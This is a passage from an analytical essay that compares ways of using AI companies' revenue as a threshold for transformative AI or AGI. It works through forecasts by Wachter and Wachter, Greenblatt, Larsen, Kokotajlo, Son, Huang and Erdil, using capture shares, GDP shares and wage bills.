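productivity factor = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

In the model, this raises the AI sector's yearly output from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion. The extra output of about $1.5 trillion would make US GDP about 5 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. This would add 0.8 percentage points a year to growth over seven years, which would be a very good result for one industry but well short of an industrial revolution.

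The larger scenarios add more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give one jump a 50 percent chance in 2029 and another a 50 percent chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. The paper uses 50 percent because that figure represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the paper gives little independent reason to think a transformation is more likely than not.

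Even the 5 percent depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that spending reflects what managers believe, and managers can be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competing companies may also overbuild because each expects to win the same customers. When Wachter and Wachter assumed that each company expected to be the only survivor, they still found productivity factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This suggests that competition can't explain the whole boom, but all five companies could still be too optimistic about AI itself.

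The inputs are also uncertain. Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies has given formal guidance. If they repeated their 2026 spending, the productivity factor would fall to about 2.4. The treatment of Amazon's warehouses makes little difference to the GDP result. If half of the $155 billion had nothing to do with AI, and that half stayed constant, the factor would rise to about 4.4, but it would apply to a sector half the size, so the addition to GDP would be the same.

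A more basic problem is that the model values the AI sector's extra output as if buyers would take any amount at the same price. Wachter and Wachter also hold the rest of the economy's output fixed, which leaves out any help AI gives other industries. These assumptions push the result in opposite directions, and it is unclear which matters more. For comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, based on the tasks AI could do, that it would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years.

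### If AI stopped improving

The argument by You and Bye that AI could become a trillion-dollar industry without further progress depends on OpenAI and Anthropic passing $300 billion in combined revenue by August 2027. At this autumn's slower pace, the two companies would reach about $270 billion by the end of that month and $300 billion in October. They could therefore still meet the condition, though a further slowdown would put that in doubt.

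The two companies have about two-thirds of the generative AI market. If they kept that share, the whole market would be around $450 billion when their revenue passed $300 billion. New customers and heavier use would then have to slightly more than double it to reach $1 trillion, which seems quite achievable. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt even an easy product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and then executives have to explain it to managers and plan how to introduce it to thousands of programmers. Bain's figure of $1.2–1.8 trillion for existing products also suggests that $1 trillion is achievable, although Bain presumably expects those products to keep getting better.

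Patel doubts this kind of argument. An AI system can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer can make as many copies of a good one as it likes. That should make AI easier to take on than a new employee, yet companies hire people all the time. Patel suspects they do so because AI still can't do the job. He has tried using language models to pick the best clips from his interviews, and says they do about a seven-out-of-ten job and can't learn from his feedback as an employee would. If progress stopped, the models would stay at that level, and Patel would presumably keep hiring people.

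Each is probably right about a different kind of work. Coding agents can find much of what they need in the code, while a video editor needs months to learn an employer's tastes. The case for reaching $1 trillion in revenue without further progress is therefore stronger if many programmers and similar workers are left to sell to.

Price competition could also hold revenue down. Patel pointed out that an AI company that stopped training new models would soon lose its profit margin, because its rivals would have better models. If no company could improve its models, their products would become more alike, and customers could choose the cheapest. Use might double while revenue hardly rose. Amodei expects margins to survive because there are only a few big companies and their models differ, but the models would probably differ less after a few years without progress.

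The claim by You and Bye seems likely to be true if progress stops at $450 billion. It would be much less certain if progress stopped today, because the market would then have to grow fivefold.

### What $1 trillion would show

$1 trillion is about 0.8 percent of world GDP, and some industries already sell more than that, so revenue of this size doesn't by itself imply a transformed economy. The amount of work it represented would depend on the capture share, the fraction of the value that AI companies keep. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, equates $2.5 trillion of AI revenue with either 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on that share. In proportion, $1 trillion would represent 10 million to 100 million jobs, or roughly 0.3 to 3 percent of the world's total. The upper end would seriously disrupt some occupations, but most people would still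 be doing much the same work.

Revenue of $1 trillion would also be far too little for the AI that Amodei has in mind. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. If such systems were in full use and their makers earned only $1 trillion, the capture share would be about 2 percent. Revenue that low would more likely mean that the systems didn't exist yet or that few customers were using them.

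Annual revenue of $1 trillion would not guarantee commercial success either. AI would have become one of the world's largest industries in record time, but the owners of the data centres could still lose money. By 2028 they will probably have spent well over $2.4 trillion, and on the assumptions above, repaying that would take at least $1.7 trillion in revenue a year.

The date when revenue passes $1 trillion would be more informative than the amount itself. If revenue keeps tripling each year, it will pass $1 trillion around May 2028, and such fast growth at that size would be hard to explain unless AI was still improving quickly. But if growth fell immediately to 26 percent a year, which is within the range You and Bye give for mature technology giants, revenue would still pass $1 trillion in late 2033.

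## A share of GDP: from a few percent to most of the world economy

Forecasters who want an AI revenue level that only a transformed economy could reach often express it as a share of GDP. Their proposals range from about 1 percent of world GDP to more than half. The percentages are hard to compare because some measure AI companies' revenue and others measure what AI adds to the economy, which could be several times as much.

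### A fifth of US GDP

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a rough estimate of this kind in reply to Ege Erdil, who had argued in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that progress would be slower. Erdil accepted that revenue growth without a slowdown pointed to the automation of all remote work within ten years, but gave that outcome only about a 30 percent chance.

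Greenblatt asked when AI would account for 20 percent of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. He assumed that AI companies would earn $20 billion in 2025, half of it in the United States, and that this would triple every year. He also assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as its makers collect in revenue:

US revenue needed = $6 trillion ÷ 10 = $600 billion

That is 60 times the $10 billion he started from, and revenue that triples every year would reach it in 3.7 years (log 60 ÷ log 3), in the first half of 2029. Most of the increase would come in the last twelve months, as US revenue rose from $200 billion to $600 billion. Greenblatt put economic growth in that year at around 10 percent. His assumptions imply slightly more, since $400 billion of extra revenue would add $4 trillion to a $30 trillion economy.

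The multiplier of 10 is the most doubtful number here. Greenblatt thought 3 or 5 might be better, because AI companies may keep more of the value or because GDP measures value badly. He said a lower multiplier would add about a year. The table shows this calculation from his starting point and from today's base of $200 billion, again assigning half of that base to the United States.

| GDP added per dollar of revenue | US revenue needed | Date from Greenblatt's 2025 start | Date from today's base |
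|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $600 billion | early 2029 | July 2028 |
| $5 | $1.2 trillion | late 2029 | March 2029 |
| $3 | $2 trillion | spring 2030 | August 2029 |
| $1 | $6 trillion | spring 2031 | August 2030 |

The dates in the last column are earlier because the market has grown faster than Greenblatt assumed, and partly because the base covers more companies.

Productivity growth over the past year is some evidence against a multiplier as high as 10. If US AI revenue tripled to $100 billion, it rose by about $67 billion. With a multiplier of 10, that would have added $670 billion to US GDP, or about 2.2 percent. But output per hour rose by only 2.4 percent, close to its long-run average, so the usual sources of productivity growth would have had to contribute almost nothing. A multiplier of 3 would imply a contribution of about 0.7 percent, which fits the data much better. The multiplier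 could still rise as companies learn to use AI properly, and some of the benefit may never appear in GDP.

The multiplier also explains how Greenblatt's threshold can be so low. AI revenue of $600 billion in the United States would go with about $1.2 trillion worldwide, or 1 percent of world GDP. With a multiplier of 10, the US revenue would add about 20 percent to US GDP, an extraordinary change, but with a multiplier of 1 it would add only 2 percent, roughly a normal year's growth.

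Greenblatt did not much like the method and thought growth would probably slow, because AI might stop improving, investors might not invest enough, or the revenue might be coming from a few industries that would soon have all the AI they wanted. He also expected chip factories to run out of spare capacity around 2029, just when revenue was projected to reach the threshold. But better systems could win customers faster than before, and AI might help companies adopt it.

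He estimated a chance of perhaps 35 percent that revenue would keep growing at least this fast and reach the threshold before 2030. He thought extrapolation made a fast transformation plausible but gave little guidance about the date if growth slowed. Someone could accept his whole calculation and still think the transformation was probably decades away.

### What the leading company earns when AGI arrives

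Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, used a single company's revenue to estimate when AGI would arrive. In early 2026 he pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion. He guessed that the leading AI company would have annual revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrived. If the tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

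Larsen defined AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the humans would. He thought the argument also worked for other reasonable definitions. Under his definition, though, AGI could exist inside a few companies before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

Larsen set the lower end at $100 billion because he thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely. He turned a judgement about dates into a revenue level, then used that level to derive a date. Revenue of $100 billion is not itself evidence of AGI, since Walmart sells about seven times as much.

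For the upper end, he reasoned that if one company earned about 10 percent of world GDP, the whole AI industry would probably earn 50 to 100 percent of world GDP and would probably have AGI. That would mean the leading company had only 10 to 20 percent of the industry's revenue. Anthropic now has about 40 percent of the generative AI market. If it kept that share until its annual revenue reached $10 trillion, the market would total $25 trillion, or about a fifth of world GDP. That would still be enormous, but it is much easier to reconcile with an economy in which people do most of the work.

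Anthropic has so far stayed close to or ahead of Larsen's trend. The figures for May and July come from the Financial Times via Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

| End of month, 2026 | Tenfold growth from $10 billion | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May | $26 billion | $47 billion |
| July | $38 billion | $65 billion |
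| October | $68 billion | $81 billion |
| December | $100 billion | about $94 billion, at the pace since July |

Anthropic was far ahead of the extrapolation in the spring but has since lost most of its lead. It will probably reach $100 billion about a month late, which is remarkably close for such a crude extrapolation. The date for $10 trillion looks much less reliable. From $81 billion, Anthropic would still get there at the end of 2028 if revenue grew tenfold each year, but it would take until early 2031 if revenue tripled each year, and until spring 2032 at the pace since July. Larsen's range spans a factor of 100 in revenue but only two years, because he assumed tenfold annual growth.

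There was already good reason to doubt that assumption when he made it. One commenter replied to Larsen that Anthropic's computing power would only roughly triple each year. The company had previously grown faster than that by giving customers a larger share of its computers. To keep growing tenfold, it would have to earn about three times as much from each unit of computing power every year. Over two years, revenue would rise by a factor of 100 and computing power by a factor of 9, so each unit would have to earn 11 times as much. In Amodei's simplified model, training takes half of the computing power, so if Anthropic stopped training new models and gave all its computers to customers, revenue per unit would only double, and only once. The commenter admitted to being surprised when Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter, but stood by the argument.

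A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which an industry can't, so You and Bye add OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's. According to another reply to Larsen, if the trend continued and OpenAI stayed on its projected path, Anthropic would be earning $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and OpenAI $800 billion. OpenAI could then make far more money by selling its computing power to Anthropic than by using it. Larsen thought revenue growth would probably slow, though he could imagine it continuing until AGI.

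### Most of the world economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has extrapolated AI revenue to a far higher threshold, most of the world economy, which he considers a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI. The project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with the leading AI companies' revenue in late 2025, which was about $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, a result Kokotajlo summarized as "Early 2030s."

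You and Bye's six-year extrapolation, which ends in 2032, starts later and from a higher level but assumes that revenue only triples each year. The dates are close because the higher starting point offsets the slower growth. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a rate of about $131 billion a year in autumn 2026, and the table shows when they would reach $100 trillion from there.

| Growth factor | Revenue of $100 trillion |
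|---|---|
| 4.1, as the AI Futures Project assumed | mid-2031 |
| 3 | late 2032 |
| 2.4, the pace of the autumn | mid-2034 |

The exact level hardly matters when revenue grows this fast. If revenue triples every year, it goes from half of today's world GDP to all of it in less than eight months.

But AI revenue might never become most of the economy, even if AI transformed it completely. Suppose AI's whole contribution shows up in GDP on top of the $120 trillion the world produces now. Then, in trillions of dollars,

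AI revenue as a share of GDP = revenue ÷ (120 + revenue ÷ capture share)

As revenue grows, the 120 matters less, and the result approaches but never exceeds the capture share. If AI companies kept 10 percent of the value they created, as Greenblatt's multiplier implies, their revenue would stay below 10 percent of GDP however much the economy grew, and could not reach Kokotajlo's threshold. AI revenue can pass half of GDP only if the companies capture more than half of the value, or if AI mostly takes over work that people already do and adds little to total output.

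You and Bye's version avoids this problem because its target, the size of today's economy, is fixed. Revenue could reach $120 trillion at any capture share, but if the share were low, AI would have transformed the economy long before then.

Kokotajlo puts some weight on the extrapolation, but less than on his group's model, which is based on measurements of what AI can do. His colleague Eli Lifland is more doubtful. He pointed out that extrapolating OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from extrapolating that of the chip maker Nvidia. Fast-growing companies also usually slow down a lot, and none has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster relying on that history would conclude that AI never will either. Lifland argued that predicting when the trend will change requires thinking about AI's abilities anyway. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but saw no huge difference in quality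 between the two methods and thought the best forecast would combine them.

The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb, originally for a different trend, that a trend will last about as long as it already has. AI revenue has grown at roughly its present rate for nearly four years. If it kept tripling every year for four more, the market would grow from $200 billion to about $16 trillion in late 2030, or 13 percent of today's world GDP. The record offers much less support for continued growth from there to most of the world economy.

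At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo also said that he would take it as evidence for shorter timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and for longer ones if it only doubled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by a factor of about 4.4 between January and the end of October, which already meets his condition for shorter timelines, though growth was slowing by the autumn.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by the spring he had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August the project added revenue to the model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines became only slightly shorter.

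### Masayoshi Son's percentages

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has predicted a share between these extremes. In June 2025 he wrote in SoftBank's *It all began with a photo* that in ten years a few companies with superintelligent AI would generate value equal to at least 5 percent of world GDP, around ¥1,300 trillion, and that their profit margins might approach 50 percent.

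At the exchange rate given in the letter, ¥1,300 trillion is about $9 trillion. That is 5 percent of about $180 trillion, so SoftBank seems to have projected ordinary growth in world GDP to 2035 and then taken 5 percent of the result. The letter cites the World Bank for GDP but doesn't explain how SoftBank chose the 5 percent, which Son called a vision he held "with deep conviction". Son probably meant sales by "value", since he went straight on to profit margins.

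His numbers have since become larger. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 Son predicted superintelligence would eventually add at least 10 percent to world GDP. Three weeks later, Ono (2026) reported in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*, he told executives in Tokyo that AI-related industries would replace about 20 percent of world GDP by 2040. Unlike the first forecast, the second doesn't necessarily imply growth, because new industries could replace 20 percent of GDP without raising total output. "AI-related industries" may also include robots, chips and power stations, which the $200 billion base leaves out.

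Son used the 20 percent figure to defend spending $5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, which he called a rounding error by comparison. Twenty percent of today's world GDP is $24 trillion, and $5 trillion would be about a fifth of that amount. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* points out that his defence was conditional and that he did not say how he arrived at the $5 trillion. SoftBank has invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, so Son has a lot to gain if investors believe him.

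Still, Son's forecasts require much slower growth than the others. To reach $9 trillion by mid-2035, AI revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year from today's base. If it tripled every year, it would reach $9 trillion in the spring of 2030. An economy that had more than eight years to adjust to that much AI revenue might look very different from one that had three and a half.

### Is the argument circular?

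Larsen seemed to argue that Anthropic will earn $10 trillion, that only a company with AGI could do that, and that Anthropic will therefore have AGI. A reader compared this to arguing that a puppy that has doubled in size over the past few weeks will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and is therefore a mutant, because only a mutant could grow that big.

One reply to the puppy comparison is that dogs are known to stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do all paid work, so its market has no comparable limit. The reader accepted this but made a narrower objection. If revenue can't reach $10 trillion without AGI, anyone who doubts that AGI is near must be at least as doubtful about the revenue. The extrapolated revenue therefore can't be an extra reason to expect AGI, because anyone who believes the extrapolation has already assumed that AGI is coming.

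Another participant thought the problem was the word "AGI". Without it, in this participant's reading, Larsen was only saying that at the present rate Anthropic's AI would take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The claim is then no longer circular, but it extrapolates from current growth, so it is only as good as the reasons to think that growth will last.

The complaint seems right about future revenue, because growth in 2027 and 2028 can't change anyone's mind until it happens. It seems wrong about revenue that the companies have already earned. Suppose a sceptic began 2026 thinking there was a 20 percent chance that AI would keep improving until it could do most jobs. The sceptic thought revenue had a 60 percent chance of growing fourfold that year if AI was going to improve that much, and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't. After seeing fourfold growth, the sceptic should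 raise the chance that AI will improve that much from 20 percent to about 43 percent (0.12 ÷ 0.28). These numbers are invented, but anyone who thought fast growth was less likely if AI was going to stall should also become more confident that it will keep improving.

How much to update on the growth depends on how well other explanations predicted it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that sceptics can no longer dismiss short timelines as speculation. In a May 2026 comment on the essay, Yarrow Bouchard replied that the growth so far also fits an investment bubble, or narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI soon. A bubble could account for some of the revenue, since start-ups spend investors' money on AI. Narrow AI seems the stronger alternative, because this year's surge came largely from coding agents. That explanation would become harder to defend if revenue grew well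 past what employers could sensibly spend on programming.

### Level and speed

Even very high revenue might not require AGI. One critic of Larsen's argument could imagine AI companies earning $10 trillion a year with systems like today's, if they had another decade to spread. The critic guessed that the world already spends about $10 trillion on engineers, doctors, lawyers and similar experts. AI could outperform nearly all of them and still be bad at comedy, physical work or AI research.

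A defender of the argument replied that a company could earn so much only if its AI were used almost everywhere, and that any serious gap in the AI's abilities would keep it out of some industries. The critic didn't think this would keep revenue below $10 trillion, and another participant added that skilled manual work might well remain such a gap. The defender then conceded the argument for a ten-year timeline but maintained it for a shorter one. If Anthropic or OpenAI reached $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, the defender argued, slightly better versions of today's AI could not explain it, because companies would not have had time to build products around them, reorganise whole industries and drive out slower competitors. AI that could directly take over a professional's job would not need that preparation.

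The defender may have conceded too much. The critic assumed a single AI company with no competition, which could charge nearly what the experts now earn. If competition cut the price to a fifth of that, earning $10 trillion would require AI to do work that would have paid people $50 trillion. Bain also estimated far less revenue for existing AI products, $1.2–1.8 trillion a year by 2031. But ten years is a long time, and nobody has good evidence about how much today's systems could eventually earn.

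Adding a time limit makes the threshold much harder to meet by diffusion alone. The table shows what it would take for the whole market to grow from $200 billion to $12 trillion, or 10 percent of today's world GDP.

| Years taken | Growth factor | Average revenue added per year, as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0% |

Over ten years, customers would have to shift about 1 percent of world GDP to AI companies each year. Much of that could come from their existing budgets for staff, software and consultants. Over three years, the yearly shift would exceed the world economy's normal growth, so either output would have to rise much faster or other industries and workers would suffer large, obvious losses of income. The five-year case is harder to judge and closest to the present pace. At the autumn's growth factor of 2.4, the market would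 reach $12 trillion in about four years and eight months.

Fast revenue growth is not enough to indicate transformative impact unless revenue is also a large share of GDP, because a company can grow fast without becoming useful across the whole economy. Moderna's annualised revenue grew 2.5-fold in one quarter of 2021, from about $7 billion, because governments wanted COVID vaccines, but its growth soon collapsed. Nvidia has kept doubling its revenue every year even after passing $100 billion, but mostly by selling chips to the AI industry.

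A combined threshold might therefore be $12 trillion of AI revenue by the end of 2029. By then, the change would probably be obvious from GDP and employment, so forecasters would learn little from the final figure. Earlier milestones are more useful because forecasters can check them sooner. To be on track, the market would have to reach about $780 billion by the end of 2027 and $3.1 trillion by the end of 2028. If it keeps growing at the autumn's pace, it will reach about $480 billion by the end of 2027.

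## A share of the world's wages

If an AI system could do everything a company's bookkeeper does, the company might pay up to the bookkeeper's salary for it. Forecasters can turn this into a revenue threshold by adding up what people earn for a given kind of work. When AI companies earn a similar amount, AI is probably doing that work.

Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in AI as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a version of the idea in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025). Older information technology was a tool that people had to operate, but AI can do work itself, so Huang argued that its market was part of the $100 trillion world economy and far larger than $1 trillion. Other people can check how a threshold of this kind was derived, unlike Son's 5 percent of GDP.

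### Erdil's $20 trillion

Ege Erdil made the best-known calculation in the April 2025 essay for Epoch AI that argued for slow progress. Erdil wanted to know when AI would automate all remote work, meaning the jobs that people can do from home. He started with the United States:

US GDP × 60% (labour's share) × 46% (the part of wages earned in jobs that people can do from home) = $7.4 trillion a year

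The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four and got $30 trillion. Most other countries have fewer remote jobs, so he cut this to $20 trillion, which he thought seemed reasonable. He did not calculate the size of the cut.

The 46 percent comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely at home. The paper found that 37 percent of jobs qualified, and because these jobs pay better than average, they account for 46 percent of wages. It also applied the classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer countries had a lower share of jobs that could be done at home. That supports Erdil's decision to cut the total, but doesn't show that a third was the right amount.

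It is also unclear how well this measures the work software could do. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound on the jobs people could plausibly do from home. But the method counts whole jobs, so it leaves out tasks such as the letters a doctor writes and the invoices a builder sends, which AI could take over without replacing either worker.

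### The same calculation with newer figures

Erdil's $7.4 trillion figure implies a US GDP of about $27 trillion, which was already out of date when he wrote. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) put the current-account deficit for the second quarter of 2026 at $246 billion, or 3.0 percent of GDP, which implies an annual GDP of about $33 trillion.

The answer also depends on what counts as pay. American employers paid $12.97 trillion in wages and salaries in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross domestic income* (2026). A broader measure, which adds benefits and employers' social contributions, reached an annual rate of $16.35 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the bank's *National Income* (2026). Neither figure includes income from self-employment.

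Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate all work, uses a higher number. In its launch announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put US pay at around $18 trillion a year and world pay at around $60 trillion. This is the same Erdil, and the announcement came out nine days before the essay. He was telling investors about an "absurdly large" market while telling forecasters that AI would probably need 20 years to take over even the remote part of it. (The two statements are compatible, since a market can be large and far away.)

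| Measure of US pay | Total per year | 46% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries only, 2025 | $13.0 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Wages, salaries and benefits, 2026 | $16.3 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | $18 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 60% of GDP, 2026 | $19.8 trillion | $9.1 trillion |

The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* puts labour's share of world GDP at 52.6 percent in 2025. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the measure covers employees' pay and benefits plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work. In a $120 trillion economy, the wage bill is therefore about $63 trillion, or roughly $17,500 for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers, so Mechanize's figure of $60 trillion was about right.

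If remote jobs earned the same share of wages worldwide as they do in the United States, 46 percent, they would earn $29 trillion of the world's $63 trillion. Applying Erdil's one-third reduction brings that to $19 trillion, so $20 trillion still looks like a fair estimate. It implies that remote jobs earn about a quarter of all pay outside the United States. That share may be a little low, because much of the pay outside the United States goes to workers in Europe and Japan, whose economies resemble the American one.

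### Seven years or twenty

To estimate when the threshold would be reached, Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI companies and large technology companies. If that revenue kept roughly doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

Erdil thought this was unrealistic. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown roughly linearly, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he considered much too pessimistic. He expected something in between.

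Nvidia's revenue has since kept to the exponential trend. It was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualised, that is a rise from $228 billion to $463 billion, while the straight line would have reached only about $308 billion. If revenue doubles every year, it will reach $20 trillion in spring 2032, at the early end of Erdil's range. Nvidia expects slower growth next quarter, however. Its forecast of about $130 billion, reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), implies growth of 12 percent, down from 20 percent in the latest quarter.

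However, a commenter under a repost of the essay by the forum user Sharmake objected that Nvidia's sales measure the resources going into AI, while a wage threshold is about the work AI produces. The objection seems right, since Nvidia's annualised revenue is more than twice the $200 billion that customers pay for generative AI, because companies are buying chips ahead of the sales they hope for. Another participant replied that chip spending had grown so fast partly because chip factories had switched from other customers to AI companies. That can only happen once, and the participant expected the trend to break between 2027 and 2033.

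Erdil's own median estimate was that automating all remote work would take about 20 years. He expected revenue growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also doubted that AI could sustain the trend by automating AI research first. Researchers need experiments and real-world data as well as ideas, so he gave only about a 10 percent chance that software progress would speed up tenfold within the decade without much more computing power.

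The figure of 20 years comes from a calculation about computing power. Erdil argued that AI's advantage over people shrinks as tasks get harder. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than 10 times faster at agentic tasks such as online research. He therefore assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaced, or about 10^15 operations per second each. All of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, enough to match 4 million brains. In 20 years, if chips keep improving at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26, or ten times the capacity of all human brains.

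Erdil took this as a natural point at which AI's work would overtake people's in economic importance. It seems too strict for remote work alone, because remote workers are a minority of the 3.6 billion people with jobs, and someone with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the hours in a week. On Erdil's assumption, AI could match remote workers with far less computing power, and so some years earlier.

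His other evidence was AI revenue per chip. In early 2025 the world had AI computing power equivalent to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and AI companies earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That was about $10,000 per chip a year, close to world output per person, and the figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become much better. If it never rose, $20 trillion of annual revenue would require 2 billion such chips. AI revenue has roughly tripled over the past year while Nvidia's sales doubled, so revenue per dollar spent on chips has probably gone up. But newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so revenue per unit of computing power may have changed less.

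### Greenblatt's $2 trillion

Greenblatt accepted that remote work was worth about $20 trillion and still arrived at a threshold one-tenth as high. As in his estimate for US GDP, he assumed that AI companies would keep about 10 percent of the value they created. Both thresholds follow from the same formula:

revenue threshold = pay for the work × capture share

Erdil: $20 trillion × 100% = $20 trillion

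Greenblatt: $20 trillion × 10% = $2 trillion

Erdil never mentioned a capture share, but setting revenue equal to pay implies a share of 100 percent. The two agreed about what the work was worth, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the capture share.

Revenue had to grow a hundredfold to get from Greenblatt's starting point of $20 billion to $2 trillion, which takes 4.2 years if it triples every year. He gave a date of late 2029, although 4.2 years from spring 2025 is nearer the middle of that year. He put the chance that revenue would stay on this trend until it reached $2 trillion at around 30 percent.

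His revenue forecast has held up well so far. From today's base of $200 billion, the market would reach $2 trillion in January 2029 if it triples every year, or in July 2029 if it grows at this autumn's slower pace. At those same rates, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in early 2031 or early 2032. The choice between the two capture shares moves the date by two to three years. The rest of the gap between Greenblatt's 2029 and Erdil's 2032 or 2033 comes from the trends they extended, since AI companies' revenue was tripling while Nvidia's was only doubling.

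None of this tests whether $2 trillion of revenue would correspond to automating all remote work. If AI companies kept 50 percent of the value, it would correspond to automating only a fifth of that work.

### Huang's fractions

Huang has given several figures for what employers might spend on AI relative to pay. In a September 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that human intelligence accounts for 55 to 65 percent of world GDP, "let's call it $50 trillion". He supposed that AI worth $10 trillion a year, a fifth of labour income, would augment it. He introduced the $10 trillion figure with "let's pick a number", so it isn't much of a forecast. Assuming a gross margin of 50 percent, he concluded that the world could spend $5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, much of which would presumably go to Nvidia.

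In the same interview, Huang used a lower fraction in his example of a single worker. An employer pays someone $100,000 a year and adds a $10,000 AI system that makes the employee two or three times as productive. If the employee's output was worth $100,000 before, the extra output is worth $100,000 to $200,000, and the AI company collects 5 to 10 percent of it. Huang's sales pitch and Greenblatt's rough guess therefore imply that AI companies capture a similar share of the value they add, though neither had measured it.

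By March 2026 the fraction was higher, at least at Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang was offering engineers AI tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use, worth nearly half their salary. Nvidia is not a typical employer, because its engineers are unusually good at using AI and heavy use of AI helps sell its chips. But the offer does show that an employer can spend the equivalent of a large fraction of a worker's salary on AI and still employ the worker.

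| AI spending as a share of pay | On remote work ($20 trillion) | On all work ($63 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Huang's single employee) | $2 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 20% (Huang's world economy) | $4 trillion | $12.6 trillion |
| 50% (roughly Nvidia's offer to engineers) | $10 trillion | $31.5 trillion |

These amounts measure something different from Erdil's, because the employer Huang describes pays for AI on top of the salary, while Erdil's threshold assumes that spending on AI replaces wages. Revenue of $2 trillion could therefore come from an economy in which AI does all remote work at a tenth of the old price, or from one in which every remote worker still has a job and a good AI assistant.

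### Why AI would sell for less than a salary

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work with $5,000 of computing power. A company with the only such system could charge almost $50,000. If a second company built an equally good one, the two could keep undercutting each other until the price was just high enough to cover the $5,000 and the development of the next model. In the long run, the price will fall between the running cost and the salary, and where it falls will depend mostly on competition.

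A capture share of 100 percent would require something close to a monopoly, or an agreement among AI companies to keep prices up. But several companies sell AI, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so Erdil's $20 trillion is better understood as an upper limit on what AI could earn by replacing today's remote workers.

However, scarce computing power could keep the price high for a while. If there were only enough chips to do 1 percent of remote work, AI companies would sell to the highest bidders, and a bank replacing expensive analysts would outbid a shop replacing a part-time bookkeeper. Erdil thought in 2025 that the supply of computing power was arguably already limiting AI use more than demand was. As companies installed more chips, they would have to find customers with less to gain, and the price would fall for everyone. The capture share may therefore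 start high and decline later, so a forecaster who measured it in 2026 could not assume the same figure for 2030.

The right threshold also depends on what AI costs to run. If Erdil is right that AI will at first be about as expensive as people on the hardest remote tasks, selling it for a tenth of the wage there would lose money. The last remote jobs to be automated would then bring in revenue close to the full salary, and the right threshold would be above Greenblatt's. Someone who expects AI to be cheap should favour a low threshold, and probably an early date.

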